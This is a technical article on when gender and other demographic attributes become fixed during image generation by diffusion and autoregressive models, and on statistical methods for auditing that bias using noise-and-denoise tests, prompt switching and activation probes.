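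They conclude that gender has a critical window, which they say confirms the intuition behind their theory, in which categories are well separated before a window. They hope that knowing the window will help people design interventions within that narrow range to make the images more diverse. They cite Raya and Ambrogioni, who found that fast samplers produced more varied images when the denoising run started late, including more racial variety among generated celebrity faces.

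The drop is too large to be chance. The standard error of an agreement rate is $\sqrt{A(1-A)/n}$, which *Concurrence of Symmetry Breaking and Nonlocality Phase Transitions in Diffusion Models* (2026) applies to the same kind of test on object classes. With 200 images, it is 2.8 percentage points at 80% agreement and 3.5 points at 50%, so a fall of 30 points has a standard error of about 4.5 points if we treat the two measurements as independent. But the fall is spread over four steps and averages 7.5 points a step, which is less than two standard errors, so 200 images can't establish that it began at step 80 rather than step 79 or 81.

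The fall is also surprisingly steep. On Stable Diffusion's standard schedule, an image keeps about 19% of its strength at step 80 of 100 and about 16% at step 84. In the simplest theoretical case, with two equally common Gaussian groups of the same spread, the signal has to shrink about threefold before agreement drops from 80% to 55%. Guidance might sharpen the transition, or men's and women's portraits may not resemble two Gaussian groups. Repeating the test with more images and more closely spaced noise levels would show whether the steepness is real.

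### What the curve measures

Suppose the noise has erased every trace of the original gender. The new label is then an independent draw from the same mix, and it matches the old one whenever both are male or both are female:

$$A_{\text{chance}} = p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

| Share of portraits labelled male | Agreement by chance | Largest possible drop | Men who come back as men | Women who come back as women |
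|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50 points | 50% | 50% |
| 70% | 58% | 42 points | 70% | 30% |
| 90% | 82% | 18 points | 90% | 10% |
| 100% | 100% | none | 100% | no women to test |

The last three columns assume complete re-randomisation. Agreement stays at 100% for a prompt that always yields men and drops most for a prompt that yields an even mix, so a larger drop indicates less bias. The formula is also symmetric, so 58% agreement could mean 70% men or 70% women. For attributes with more categories, chance agreement is the sum of the squared shares. If one of seven ethnic groups accounts for 70% of the portraits and the others for 5% each, chance agreement is 50.5%, almost the same as for an even split between two groups.

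Between the two extremes, agreement depends on how much the noisy state still reveals. Let $q(x_t)$ be the probability that a noisy state $x_t$ comes back as a man. Khilar (2026), in *When Does a Diffusion Model Decide What to Draw?*, calls this the committor, a term from the study of rare transitions in chemistry and physics. For a model that exactly reverses the noising, the old and new labels are two independent draws with the same probability $q$, and averaging over all noisy states gives

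$$A(t) = p^2 + (1-p)^2 + 2\,\mathrm{Var}[q(x_t)]$$

When every noisy state still determines the gender, $q$ is always 0 or 1, its variance is $p(1-p)$, and agreement is 100%. When the states contain no information about gender, $q$ equals $p$ everywhere and agreement falls to chance. Only the variance term depends on timing, and the rest of the formula depends only on the plain count.

To compare prompts with different mixes, an auditor can rescale agreement so that 1 means perfect and 0 means chance:

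$$K(t) = \frac{A(t)-A_{\text{chance}}}{1-A_{\text{chance}}}$$

Kang, Levi and colleagues (2026) make a similar correction in *Sampling Data with Chains of Forward-Backward Diffusion Steps*. They repeatedly noise and denoise a sample, and subtract the similarity expected between two independent samples. Without such a correction, a fixed threshold can fail completely. For two equally common classes, Biroli and colleagues place the transition at the noise level where two copies of one noisy state, denoised separately, end in the same class with probability 0.775. If a prompt yields 90% men, agreement never falls that low, because even two independent portraits match in gender with probability 0.82.

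The formula can also be used to estimate the gender mix of the laboratory technician portraits. Li and Chen don't report how many of the 200 portraits CLIP labelled male. But if denoising leaves the mix unchanged, agreement of 50% requires a nearly even mix. The share of men would lie between roughly 31% and 69%, allowing for sampling error of about 7 points. So the one published gender window may come from a prompt with no strong gender skew, at least by CLIP's labels. This inference fails if denoising changed the mix, because new portraits that split evenly would agree with the old labels half the time whatever the original share of men.

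### Men and women who swap

Kang and colleagues prove that an exact denoiser does leave the mix unchanged. Write $P(x)$ for the probability that the model generates image $x$, and $U_t(x',x)$ for the probability that $x$ comes back as $x'$ after noising to level $t$ and denoising. Then

$$U_t(x',x)\,P(x) = U_t(x,x')\,P(x')$$

By Bayes' rule, both sides equal the probability of drawing $x$ and $x'$ independently from the same noisy state. Summing over all portraits shows that, at every noise level, as many portraits of men become portraits of women as the reverse.

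Li and Chen write that if the male and female classes are not well separated at $t = 80$, the test should return "a more equal mix of images from both classes". This is true of a batch that starts with only one gender, provided the model generates both from the prompt. But if the auditor starts with an ordinary sample from the prompt and 90% of the portraits show men, about 90% of the new ones will too, however much noise the auditor adds.

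Suppose that 900 of 1,000 portraits show men and 100 show women, and that 45 of the men come back as women. On average, 45 of the women must then come back as men. Overall agreement is 91%, but 95% of the men keep their label and only 55% of the women do. An auditor who looked only at overall agreement might think that the noise had barely affected gender, when $K$ has already fallen to 0.5.

Women in this example are nine times as likely to switch as men, only because there are nine times as many men. The same arithmetic may explain part of a result in *Don't Play Favorites* (Um, Lee and Ye, 2023). *Don't Play Favorites* noised celebrity faces to 90% of the full schedule and looked at the clean prediction. Typical faces kept their pose and gender, but unusual ones lost their distinctive features and took on common ones. The paper calls the unusual faces "minority" samples because they have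 rare features such as glasses or hats, not because they belong to a demographic group. A clean prediction is also an average, not a finished sample. Still, even a perfect denoiser would pull unusual faces towards the majority at that noise level, so this result alone doesn't show a fault in the network.

Khilar's experiments on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes such as horses and trucks, give evidence that when a model commits to a class is distinct from how often it generates each class. Khilar compared how classes separate during a model's runs with how they separate in real images under noise. NVIDIA's EDM model generated some classes too often and others too rarely, but once Khilar reweighted the real images to the same proportions, the timing matched. An older model had the wrong proportions and also committed to a class about 20% too late. Unequal proportions can also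 move the apparent window, because the smaller class emerges as a distinct group later in denoising. An auditor therefore can't work out the size of a skew from the position of the window, and also needs to count the images generated for each group.

### What one experiment leaves open

The technician result comes from one prompt and one model. Other occupations will have different gender mixes, and gender may be settled at a different point in a close-up of a face than in a full-length figure in a workshop, where the cues to gender take up less of the picture. Nobody seems to have run the test on a rectified-flow model such as FLUX.1. Li and Chen don't give the guidance scale, which can change both the gender mix and when gender is settled. Their step numbers apply only to their own noise schedule.

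Another weakness is that CLIP had to label every face male or female, and a borderline face can switch label after a trivial change. Such faces could account for some of the disagreement before the window, where agreement was already below 100%. Conversely, a surviving detail such as long hair can keep the label the same even when the face has changed substantially.

Later research has mostly used other methods. *Efficient Fairness Auditing Across Guidance Scales in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) uses denoising trajectories from many seeds to estimate the demographic mix itself, and compares it with a reference chosen in advance. The work closest to the portrait test is *Toward Trustworthy Portrait Editing* (2026), which audits three models that edit a supplied photograph. Skin became lighter in 62–71% of the edited portraits, and perceived race shifted more often for people who were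 not White. The audit can't locate a window, because the models follow an editing instruction and the noise level isn't varied. Its results still show why agreement rates should be reported separately for each starting group, since an overall rate would hide that difference.

There also seems to be no direct test of Li and Chen's hope, which would involve measuring a gender window and then intervening inside and outside it. The indirect evidence is mixed. *FairGen* (2025) tried a debiasing method in the first, middle and last quarter of the denoising steps. It worked poorly in the first quarter, where Li and Chen's window lies, because later steps weakened its effect. In the last quarter it made the images match the prompt less well, so the middle was the best compromise. The steering method in *FAIRFLOW*, however, acts only in the early steps, at noise levels from 1.0 down to 0.7. *FAIRFLOW*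 justifies this range by citing earlier research on when high-level features form. The methods differ too much for a direct comparison, but the step at which gender settles may not be the best step for changing it.

### A stronger version of the test

A better experiment would start by counting the men and women generated for about ten prompts, then keep prompts that range from an even mix to about 90% men or women. For each one, the auditor would generate portraits until there were at least 200 of each gender, which takes about 2,000 portraits when 90% are men. The larger sample is worthwhile because the first 200 portraits would include only about 20 women, and a retention rate of 50% among them would have a standard error of 11 points. Adding "female" to the prompt would require fewer portraits, but the women it produces may differ from those the neutral prompt produces.

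The auditor would then plot two curves, the share $S_M(t)$ of men who come back as men and the share $S_F(t)$ of women who come back as women. Overall agreement for the original prompt is $p\,S_M + (1-p)\,S_F$, with $p$ taken from the plain count and not from the balanced sample. Under an exact denoiser, the swaps balance, which implies

$$\frac{S_M(t)-p}{1-p} = \frac{S_F(t)-(1-p)}{p} = K(t)$$

The two raw curves will differ widely for a skewed prompt, but the rescaled ones should coincide. If the rescaled curves differ by more than sampling error, denoising is shifting the mix towards one gender. Guidance, an imperfect network, a coarse sampler or the labeller could all cause the gap. Repeating the test at a guidance scale of 1 and with a second labeller would help to tell these causes apart.

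Each portrait should also get several independent noise draws at each level. *Concurrence of Symmetry Breaking and Nonlocality Phase Transitions in Diffusion Models* used 40, but even five would help. *U-Turn Diffusion* (2023) found that an image's original class can vanish at one noise level and reappear at a higher one, so a single series of pictures can mislead. With an exact denoiser, average agreement cannot rise as noise increases, so a clear rise would be another warning sign. Results from the same portrait are correlated, so confidence intervals should come from resampling whole portraits.

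Two controls take little compute. Encoding and decoding each portrait with no added noise shows how often the labeller assigns a different label to a nearly identical picture. Starting from pure noise with new seeds should reproduce the plain count. The results should give noise levels as signal strengths, such as 19%, rather than step numbers.

With 400 portraits, 15 noise levels and five draws, the test takes 30,000 partial denoising runs per prompt, compared with 2,000 full runs for the count in the 90% case. That much computation is justified mainly for a prompt whose count already shows a skew, when someone plans to intervene during denoising and needs to know where to try first.

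## Changing the prompt partway through denoising

An auditor can start a run with a neutral prompt, add the word "female" partway through, and check whether the finished picture shows a woman. Moving the switch to different steps shows how late the prompt can still change the result. The noise-and-denoise test keeps the prompt fixed and measures how long a feature survives, so the two tests can give different answers for the same model. In *Temporal Concept Dynamics in Diffusion Models via Prompt-Conditioned Interventions*, Görgün, Sammani and colleagues (2025) ran the prompt-switching test on five models for features including gender, age and ethnicity.

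### How the test works

1. Write a base prompt, such as "a realistic photo of a person", and a concept prompt that adds one thing to it, such as "a realistic photo of an old person".
2. Generate images from the base prompt and discard every seed whose image already shows an old person.
3. Start again from a remaining seed with the base prompt and stop at a chosen step, $t_s$.
4. Switch to the concept prompt and finish the image.
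5. Ask a vision-language model, which answers questions about pictures, whether the person in the image is old.
6. Repeat for every possible switching step and for 100 seeds.

Without the second step, the test would attribute old people to the new prompt even when they would have appeared anyway. Some concepts appear so often with the base prompt that too few usable seeds remain. For example, Stable Diffusion 2.1 often puts mountains in "a realistic photo of a landscape". In such cases, Görgün and colleagues add negative guidance, which pushes sampling away from a named concept while the base prompt is in use. This alone did not reliably keep the concept out, so they still filter the seeds afterwards.

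The share of runs in which the concept appears is the concept insertion success, $C(\tau)$. The scale $\tau$ runs from 1 at pure noise to 0 at the finished image, so a switch at $\tau = 0.6$ comes after 40% of the run. Two crossing times and the width between them summarise the curve:

$$\tau_q=\min\{\tau : C(\tau)\ge q\},\qquad W=\tau_{70}-\tau_{50}$$

$\tau_{50}$ is the latest time at which switching the prompt still works half the time, and $\tau_{70}$ is the latest at which it works 70% of the time. When $W$ is small, success falls steeply, so a switch that usually works can usually fail if it is made a few steps later. In all the categories and models tested, switching earlier never lowered the average success rate, so each crossing time is well defined whenever the curve reaches that level.

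They settled on 100 seeds after running 1,000 on Stable Diffusion 2.1 and checking how many gave a stable curve. At 50% success, 100 seeds give a standard error of 5 percentage points. If success falls by 20 points over 12% of the run, as it does for accessories in that model, the error in $\tau_{50}$ is about 3% of the run, or 1.5 steps out of 50.

### When features of people lock in

The experiments cover about 800 descriptions, made by placing each of roughly 100 concepts in eight contexts. Three of the models are diffusion models in the older sense (Stable Diffusion 2.1, SDXL and PixArt-alpha) and two are rectified-flow models (Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1-dev). The vision-language model is Qwen-VL-3B.

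Properties of the whole scene, such as style, weather, season and time of day, lock in first, so the prompt has to name them early. Age and gender lock in around the middle of the run. Ethnicity stays open longer than age and gender in Stable Diffusion 2.1 and SDXL, and accessories such as glasses are usually the last of the human features to lock in. The paper plots the crossing times for age, gender and ethnicity as dots on a chart and gives no figures for them, so this ordering is more useful than any exact step one might read off the chart. It does give figures for accessories, converted here to the share of the run already completed at the switch:

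| Model | Latest switch that works 70% of the time | Latest switch that works 50% of the time | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 42% | 54% | 12 points |
| SDXL | 47% | 59% | 12 points |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 38% | 47% | 9 points |

In Stable Diffusion 3.5, physical traits lock in sooner than accessories, reaching the 50% crossing after 31% of the run. Görgün and colleagues conclude that rectified-flow models generally lock concepts in earlier and more sharply than diffusion models.

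That conclusion depends on how a share of the run converts into a noise level. On the standard schedule of Stable Diffusion 2.1, the 50% crossing for accessories falls where the image signal is about 0.71 times as strong as the noise. For Stable Diffusion 3.5, $\tau_{50}$ is 0.53. If 0.53 is the noise fraction, the signal-to-noise ratio is 0.47/0.53, or 0.89, and accessories lock in at a *lower* noise level than in the older model. But the scheduler released with Stable Diffusion 3.5 takes more of its steps at high noise. If 0.53 is the share of steps still to run, the noise fraction is about 0.77 and the ratio about 0.30, so accessories do lock in at a higher noise level. The paper describes evenly spaced steps for every model, which doesn't settle which reading is correct. An operator who only wants to know at which step to change a prompt can use the published numbers as they are.

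Several checks support the method, though none tests demographic attributes. Four vision-language models produced closely matching curves for six animals. Rewording the prompts left the timing largely unchanged for animals, handmade objects and common actions. The timing for "female" would probably also be robust to rewording, but ethnicity is harder because vision-language models may be far less consistent in labelling people as Latino than in labelling animals as horses.

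### Unusual combinations need an earlier prompt

The finding most useful to a bias audit comes from Görgün and colleagues' comparison of the same concept in different contexts in SDXL. Unusual combinations, such as a female football player or a male cashier, had to enter the prompt earlier. The pattern extends beyond gender. "Scrubs" has to enter earlier for a person in a street than for one in a hospital, while the reverse is true of "suit". A baby can enter later in a playground scene than in a bus stop scene, and the reverse is true of a teenager.

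The crossed comparisons make this convincing because they rule out the possibility that streets are simply harder to edit than hospitals. Testing only scrubs would have left that possibility open, but the suit can be added to the street scene at a later denoising step than to the hospital scene.

The words "football player" may push the image towards a man, so "female" has to outweigh them early enough in denoising. *DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) found a similar effect for colours in FLUX.1-schnell, a fast rectified-flow model. On the prompts for a white stop sign, a black ladybug and a blue pomegranate, the model produced the requested colour in only 16.7% of images. Features that respond to "stop sign" pushed the image towards red and outweighed the features for "white". Suppressing a red image feature together with three such associations gave the right colour in 26 to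 30 of the 30 images for each prompt. Nobody seems to have traced the same competition between gender and occupation.

### Turning the gap into a measure of bias

If "male" can be added to the prompt for a football player later than "female" can and still show up in the picture, the gap between the two curves could measure how strongly the model ties the occupation to men. The simplest version subtracts one $\tau_{50}$ from the other, but this fails when a curve never reaches 50%. Görgün and colleagues leave the crossing time undefined in that case, so an average can omit the most resistant combinations.

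The area under the curve avoids the problem. Write $u = 1-\tau$ for the share of the run completed at the switch, and

$$A=\int_0^1 C(u)\,du$$

If each seed has a single cut-off after which the switch stops working, $A$ is the average position of that cut-off, with seeds that never respond counted as zero. Suppose $A$ is 0.55 for "male" and 0.45 for "female", a gap of 0.10, or five steps in a run of 50. With 100 seeds for each gender and cut-offs as spread out as those for accessories in Stable Diffusion 2.1, the 95% margin of error would be about 0.06, or three steps, so this gap would be detectable but a gap of two steps would not.

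But "male" might be a more effective word than "female" in any prompt. To allow for this, an auditor should measure the same gap for a neutral subject such as "a person" and subtract it:

$$B=(A_{\text{male}}-A_{\text{female}})_{\text{football player}}-(A_{\text{male}}-A_{\text{female}})_{\text{person}}$$

A positive $B$ means that the football context favours men beyond any general difference between the two words. The design is crossed, as it was for the scrubs and the suit.

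The seeds are a bigger problem because the two curves can never share one. The curve for "female" has to start from seeds that show men, and the curve for "male" from seeds that show women. If the neutral prompt yields 95% men, finding 100 seeds that show women takes about 2,000 images. An auditor who uses negative guidance to save time would apply it only to the "male" curve. Once the switch removes that guidance, the model could drift back to a man even without the new word, which would make "male" appear to work unusually late. The resulting gap between the curves would be in the direction the auditor expects. The auditor can measure this effect with a control run that removes the negative guidance at the same step but keeps the neutral prompt. If a prompt always yields women, the "female" curve has no seeds without negative guidance, so the method is hardest to apply to the most skewed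 prompts.

The results can also depend on what the picture has to show. The model may draw female football players badly even when the prompt names them from the start, and the vision-language model may fail to recognise a woman in a helmet. Either problem would lower the whole curve, including its value at the first step, so audits should always report that value beside the gap. The size of the visual change matters too. In SDXL, "Asian" could be added to the prompt later than other ethnicities and still affect pictures of chefs and doctors. If unusual combinations have to be introduced earlier, this would mean that Asian chefs and doctors are typical for the model. It could equally mean that a few late changes to a face are enough for the vision-language model to answer yes.

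An early cut-off may also have more than one cause in the training data. *Concept Reachability in Diffusion Models* (2025) treats scarce concepts and concepts tied to one another as different obstacles, and builds training sets that separate them. The gap can't show whether the training data has few pictures of female football players or plenty whose captions just read "football player".

The gap measures how strongly a context resists a change, not the demographic mix of the images. A model could produce men and women equally often for "a football player" and still resist a late switch, and a user who writes "female football player" from the start may get one every time. To find out whether the gap adds anything to a plain count of men and women, an auditor would need to measure both for a few dozen occupations. If the two always agreed, the count would be the better test because it takes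 far less computation. With 50 switching points and 100 seeds, one curve takes as much computation as about 2,550 complete images. Ten switching points would reduce that to about 550.

An audit might also cover attributes other than gender, and combining attributes could change how late each one can enter the image. In a small test on Stable Diffusion 2.1, "female" and "Asian" behaved much the same together as separately, but "female" and "sketch" could both enter later when the prompt added them together. An audit of older Black women, for example, should therefore measure that combination directly.

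### Why removal is harder to interpret

The test also works in reverse. The run starts with "an old person", switches to "a person", and the vision-language model checks whether the person still looks old. Görgün and colleagues tried this on Stable Diffusion 2.1 and SDXL and found that removing an attribute stopped working considerably earlier in the run than adding one did. They did not use the reverse test as a main measure because its results were less stable and harder to interpret.

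One reason they give is that the concept has a head start, because its prompt has shaped the run from the first step. Another is that removal means different things for different concepts. Glasses can be removed from a face without putting anything in their place, but night has to be replaced with another time of day.

Gender adds a further difficulty because "a football player" doesn't exclude women, so a woman who remains after the switch still fits the new prompt. Whether she remains depends on how strongly the neutral prompt favours men. This complicates the study of timing, but it is close to what a bias auditor wants to know. An auditor could start half the runs with "a female football player" and half with "a male football player", switch both to "a football player" at the same step, and compare how many people change gender in each direction. If far more women change into men than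 the reverse, the neutral prompt favours men. Counting the men and women generated from the neutral prompt alone would probably reveal the same preference, so the comparison would mainly add information about when it takes effect.

### Why a late change of prompt fails

Mazur and colleagues looked for the reason inside FLUX.1-schnell, which generates an image in only four steps. Its first 19 layers process the text and the image in separate streams that exchange information. The researchers trained small auxiliary networks to break the model's internal calculations down into features, many of which respond to one recognisable thing, such as cats. They could then suppress the "cat" features in the text stream at some steps but not at others.

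Suppression during the first two steps removed the cat in 26 of 36 images (72.2%), while the same suppression during the last two steps removed it in none. The people who labelled the images didn't know when suppression had been applied. Zero out of 36 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 8%, but that is still far below the rate for the first two steps.

They also estimated how much of the input to selected image features came from each stream, for 20 prompt-feature pairs. The text stream's share fell from 89.9% at the first step to 5.4% at the last. By then the network works almost entirely from the picture it has already formed, so a new word in the prompt has little effect. FLUX.1-dev, tested at matching noise levels, showed nearly the same decline, from 77.9% to 6.1%. In Stable Diffusion 3.5-medium, the text share fell only from 91.5% to 36.1%. Rectified-flow models therefore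 differ, and an auditor shouldn't assume that a window measured on FLUX holds for Stable Diffusion 3.5.

The estimates hold the network's attention pattern fixed, so they can't explain why it attends less to the text, and they cover only layers where the streams are separate. The suppression experiment doesn't depend on these simplifications because it measures the effect on the finished image. However, it concerns cats rather than people, and removing a concept is easier than replacing it. Suppressing the features for "dog" removed the dog in 29 of 36 images but produced a cat in only one. By analogy, suppressing features for "man" to get more women might instead produce figures of no clear gender, or no people at all.

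### Generators without denoising steps

Autoregressive generators, which build an image one piece (token) at a time, have no noise levels to test. In *LOCUS*, Huang (2026) asked whether they have comparable windows. The main experiments used Janus-Pro, which produces 576 tokens row by row from the top. Huang ran two prompts that differed in one word, such as "a red car" and "a blue car", and copied the internal states for the first part of one run into the other. Huang then measured how much of the sequence had to be copied before half of the images changed to the other colour.

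Position changed after 15% of the sequence, age after 28%, colour after 32% and material after 40%. The result for age comes from ten pairs of prompts, with a 95% confidence interval from 23% to 38%. The 13 attributes did not include gender or ethnicity. Position also came before colour in the two other generators Huang tested, LlamaGen-XL and Lumina-mGPT 2.0.

These percentages aren't comparable with the crossing times for diffusion models. Copying the start of a run and then continuing with the other prompt resembles the removal test more than the insertion test. The windows also depend on the layout of the picture. When Huang copied single bands of rows in Janus-Pro, bands in the upper middle of the image changed an object's colour most often, and bands in the bottom third never did. A portrait audit of such a model would have to account for where the face is in the picture, as well as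 how far the run has got.

### Settled by default, but still open to change

The gender of a generated person can be predictable long before it is fixed. In Li and Chen's test on Stable Diffusion 2.1, the gender of laboratory technicians settled at about 16–20% of the run when the prompt stayed the same. In the prompt-switching test on the same model, gender could still change around the middle of the run. The tests used different prompts and settings, so the exact gap between these two points is uncertain, but the results are compatible. After a fifth of the run, the image may already be likely to show a man, but switching to a prompt that contains the word "female" can still change that.

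The difference is greatest with a deterministic sampler, where the seed already determines the default outcome. In *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*, Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi (2025) found a similar separation for scene layout. They could predict the final layout surprisingly well from the network's internal activity before the first step was complete, yet interventions could still change it in the early stages. By the middle stages, the layout was fixed and only the style could still be changed.

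An auditor can measure both properties from one saved state. With a random sampler, finish the image several times with the neutral prompt, then several times with "female" added. For a state whose default outcome might be a man:

| Neutral prompt gives | Adding "female" gives | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Men and women | Nearly always women | Gender is still open |
| Nearly always men | Nearly always women | The default is settled, but the prompt can change it |
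| Nearly always men | Nearly always men | Gender is locked in |
| Men and women | The same mix as before | The added word has no effect, or the labels are unreliable |

The moment in the second row is the most useful to an operator, who could wait until the likely gender is clear and then change the prompt only in the runs where a change is needed. Steering methods that balance a model's output could intervene at the same point.

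A signal that reveals an attribute in an unfinished image may not be enough to change that attribute. Huang could read an object's colour from Janus-Pro's internal states with 67.1% accuracy, compared with 10% for guessing. Adding the colour signal to the start of the sequence overrode a conflicting prompt in only 26.7% of trials, no better than adding a random signal. Adding it throughout the sequence worked nearly every time.

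## Reading a demographic attribute from unfinished images

An operator who wants to change only the runs that are likely to produce an image of a man must first identify those runs. An auditor can use the same information to see when a skew appears during denoising. Both need to score the attribute at each intermediate state, which they can do from the unfinished image or from the network's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers.

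### Scoring the picture

The simplest method uses CLIP. The auditor decodes the state into a picture, measures its similarity $s_m$ to a phrase such as "a photo of a man" and $s_f$ to "a photo of a woman", and turns the two into a score between 0 (feminine) and 1 (masculine):

$$a_t=\frac{e^{100\,s_m}}{e^{100\,s_m}+e^{100\,s_f}}$$

The factor of 100 comes from the released CLIP models and makes the score very sensitive. A difference of only 0.01 between the two similarities moves the score from 0.5 to 0.73, so the score can be far from 0.5 even when the picture shows very little.

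The auditor can decode either the latent itself or the clean prediction. In the early steps the latent is too noisy for CLIP to read well, while the clean prediction averages over many possible finished images. If $f$ stands for decoding and scoring, the auditor wants the first of these quantities and gets the second:

$$\mathbb E\big[f(x_0)\mid x_t\big]\qquad\text{and}\qquad f\big(\mathbb E[x_0\mid x_t]\big)$$

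Suppose half of the possible finished images show men and half show women. Their scores average about 0.5, but averaging the images gives a blurred face unlike the pictures used to train CLIP, and its score could fall almost anywhere.

d'Audiffret, Vladimirova and Franceschi (2026), in *Debias Anything*, avoid this problem with a small extra network, trained once per model. It takes the activations at a given noise level and estimates the average encoding of the finished image, which they then compare with a pair of phrases. They tested it on a model of celebrity faces by adding noise to 500 photographs for each label. For gender, the new method and the clean prediction separated the labels about equally well up to the point where an image keeps about 10% of its strength. For eyeglasses, the activations worked better. So the clean prediction may be good enough for gender in close-up portraits,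 but an auditor shouldn't assume the same for attributes that take up less of the picture.

### Reading the activations directly

A more common method trains a simple classifier, called a probe, on the activations. *Balancing Act* (2024) used a separate linear probe for each of 49 denoising steps, and training all 49 for one attribute took about eight minutes. CLIP supplied the gender and race labels, but its eyeglasses labels were inaccurate, so the researchers used the dataset's own labels for that attribute. Label errors limit how well a probe can work, and accuracy tests may miss these errors because the tests usually use the same kind of labels.

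The prompts used to train a probe also matter. *Dissecting and Mitigating Diffusion Bias via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained its classifiers for Stable Diffusion on images from prompts that named the attributes, such as "a male old Indian person". Audits usually concern prompts that don't specify these attributes, so *Attention, May I Have Your Decision?* (Zaleska, Popek and colleagues, 2026) generated images from neutral prompts such as "a photo of a person", labelled the images afterwards, and trained probes to predict the label from each layer at each step of Stable Diffusion 1.5.

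Zaleska and colleagues also checked whether the two kinds of prompt produce different activations. A probe could distinguish images of men generated from a neutral prompt from those generated from "a photo of a man" with 62% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. For women, accuracy was 71%. They conclude that the model uses one mechanism to determine an attribute the prompt leaves open and another to follow an explicit word. The result does not fully support this conclusion, because the word "man" affects the activations throughout the run and a probe might simply detect the word. Probes trained on neutral prompts and probes trained on gendered prompts worked equally well for steering images towards a balanced mix, which suggests that the two kinds of prompt share much of their representation of gender.

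The probes worked best on self-attention layers, where parts of the picture exchange information, and less well on cross-attention layers, which bring in the prompt. This makes sense for a prompt that doesn't mention gender, since the starting noise must account for most of the difference between seeds. The probes were weak in the first 15 steps, and the researchers began steering only after that.

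A probe of this kind can't explain a skew, however, because it learns only what separates the runs that produce images of men from those that produce images of women. If the word "surgeon" pushes every run towards a man, that push is present in both groups and doesn't help the probe tell them apart. The probe can therefore predict accurately which runs will produce women without showing why so few do.

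### Comparing neutral and gendered prompts

An auditor can look for a bias that all runs share by changing the prompt and keeping the seed. Wu, Nakashima and Garcia (2023), in *Stable Diffusion Exposed*, took captions containing "person" or "people" and replaced that word to make a feminine and a masculine version of each. They then compared the neutral version with each gendered version by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way. The table gives their averages for 418 captions with five seeds each.

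| Model | Prompt encoding: neutral and feminine | Prompt encoding: neutral and masculine | Final latent: neutral and feminine | Final latent: neutral and masculine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 0.909 | 0.931 | 0.770 | 0.798 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.0 | 0.980 | 0.982 | 0.767 | 0.790 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 0.980 | 0.982 | 0.755 | 0.782 |

The neutral version is closer to the masculine one in every row. The same held for captions from three other datasets, for a set of prompts about professions, and for a single caption run with 1,000 seeds on Stable Diffusion 2.0. The direction of the result is therefore well supported for these models.

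Wu and colleagues conclude that the bias originates in the text encoding and carries through to the image. The similarities are compatible with that but don't establish it. In the two later models the gap in the prompt encodings is only 0.002, and a cosine in one space has no fixed relation to a cosine in another. The gap between the final latents could also arise because the neutral prompt already produces men on most seeds, which would make its pictures resemble those from the masculine prompt. Testing the text encoder's role would require altering the encoding and checking whether the mix of men and women changed.

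What they call the "denoising space" contains only the final latent, so the study doesn't show when the gap appears. An auditor could extend it to every step with the clean predictions from the neutral, masculine and feminine runs:

$$D_t=\cos\big(\hat x_0^{\,n},\hat x_0^{\,m}\big)-\cos\big(\hat x_0^{\,n},\hat x_0^{\,f}\big)$$

A positive $D_t$ means the neutral run is closer to the masculine one at that step. Comparing clean predictions works better here than comparing latents, because all three runs start from the same noise and their latents stay almost identical for the first few steps.

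Part of any such gap will reflect the scene rather than the person. Wu and colleagues found that objects named in the prompt appeared at similar rates for each gender, while objects the model added on its own appeared at different rates. On a scale from 0 (only with feminine prompts) to 1 (only with masculine ones), "family" scored 0.11 and "baseball team" 0.91 in Stable Diffusion 2.0. A CLIP score for a whole unfinished image may pick up the same associations before a face is readable.

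Mandal, Leavy and Little (2024), in *Generated Bias*, also compare the text with the finished image, but they use the difference to estimate how much bias the denoising adds. They measure how much closer a concept such as "nurse" lies to men than to women, once among generated images ($II$) and once among texts ($TT$), and define

$$\delta=\big|\,|II|-|TT|\,\big|$$

For "nurse", $\delta$ was 0.06 in both DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion 2. Because $\delta$ is an absolute value, denoising that reduced the bias by 0.06 would get the same value. Similarities between images and similarities between texts can also differ in scale for reasons unrelated to gender. The second measure divides an association computed from both images and text by one computed from text alone, so it becomes unstable when the text association is close to zero. This may be why gymnastics reached 26 in both models while engineers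 scored below 2. Neither measure uses an intermediate state, so neither can show where in the denoising run a bias appears.

### Asking questions about the activations

Probes need a list of attributes in advance. In *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language*, Yamamoto, Yoshida and Shimizu (2026) instead trained a language model to answer open questions about images that Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium had not finished generating. A small network condenses the diffusion model's activations into 64 vectors, which the language model receives along with a question such as "What is the person wearing?". It was trained on about 2.5 million questions and answers about 500,000 generated images.

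They trained separate versions for steps 6, 13 and 21 of a 28-step run, when the latent is about 91%, 77% and 47% noise. Step 6 is noisier than the window in which Li and Chen saw gender settle, though that was in a different model. For each step they asked 3,000 questions about details the prompt had specified and 3,000 about details it had left open. Accuracy hardly changed between steps for the specified details but tended to rise for the open ones as denoising went on, as one would expect if the model fills those in gradually.

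At all three steps, the answers were more accurate than those of a larger vision-language model given the decoded clean prediction. The advantage was greatest at step 6, when many details in the picture were still blurred or missing. Accuracy collapsed when Yamamoto and colleagues withheld the activations or swapped them between images, so the language model wasn't just guessing from the question. Layout, lighting and viewpoint were readable early, while clothing, hair and colour became much more readable later.

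The evidence is indirect for a bias audit because apparent age shares a broad category with clothing, hair and facial expression, and gender and ethnicity have no separate category. Yamamoto and colleagues also discarded questions whose answers another language model could guess confidently from the wording alone. This is sensible for a general test, but it may have removed cases where a stereotype gives the right answer, such as the gender of a nurse. An auditor would want to restore those cases and add a stricter control that swaps activations only between runs of the same prompt. If the answers stayed the same after the swap, they would be coming from the stereotype.

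Yamamoto and colleagues point out that a wrong answer is also ambiguous, because the activations may lack the detail or the language model may have failed to extract it. They tested one image model with one training seed, and a language model graded the answers without a human check. Each of the three versions took almost nine days to train on one high-end processor. A linear probe takes far less compute for an audit of gender alone.

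### Predicting the mix at other guidance scales

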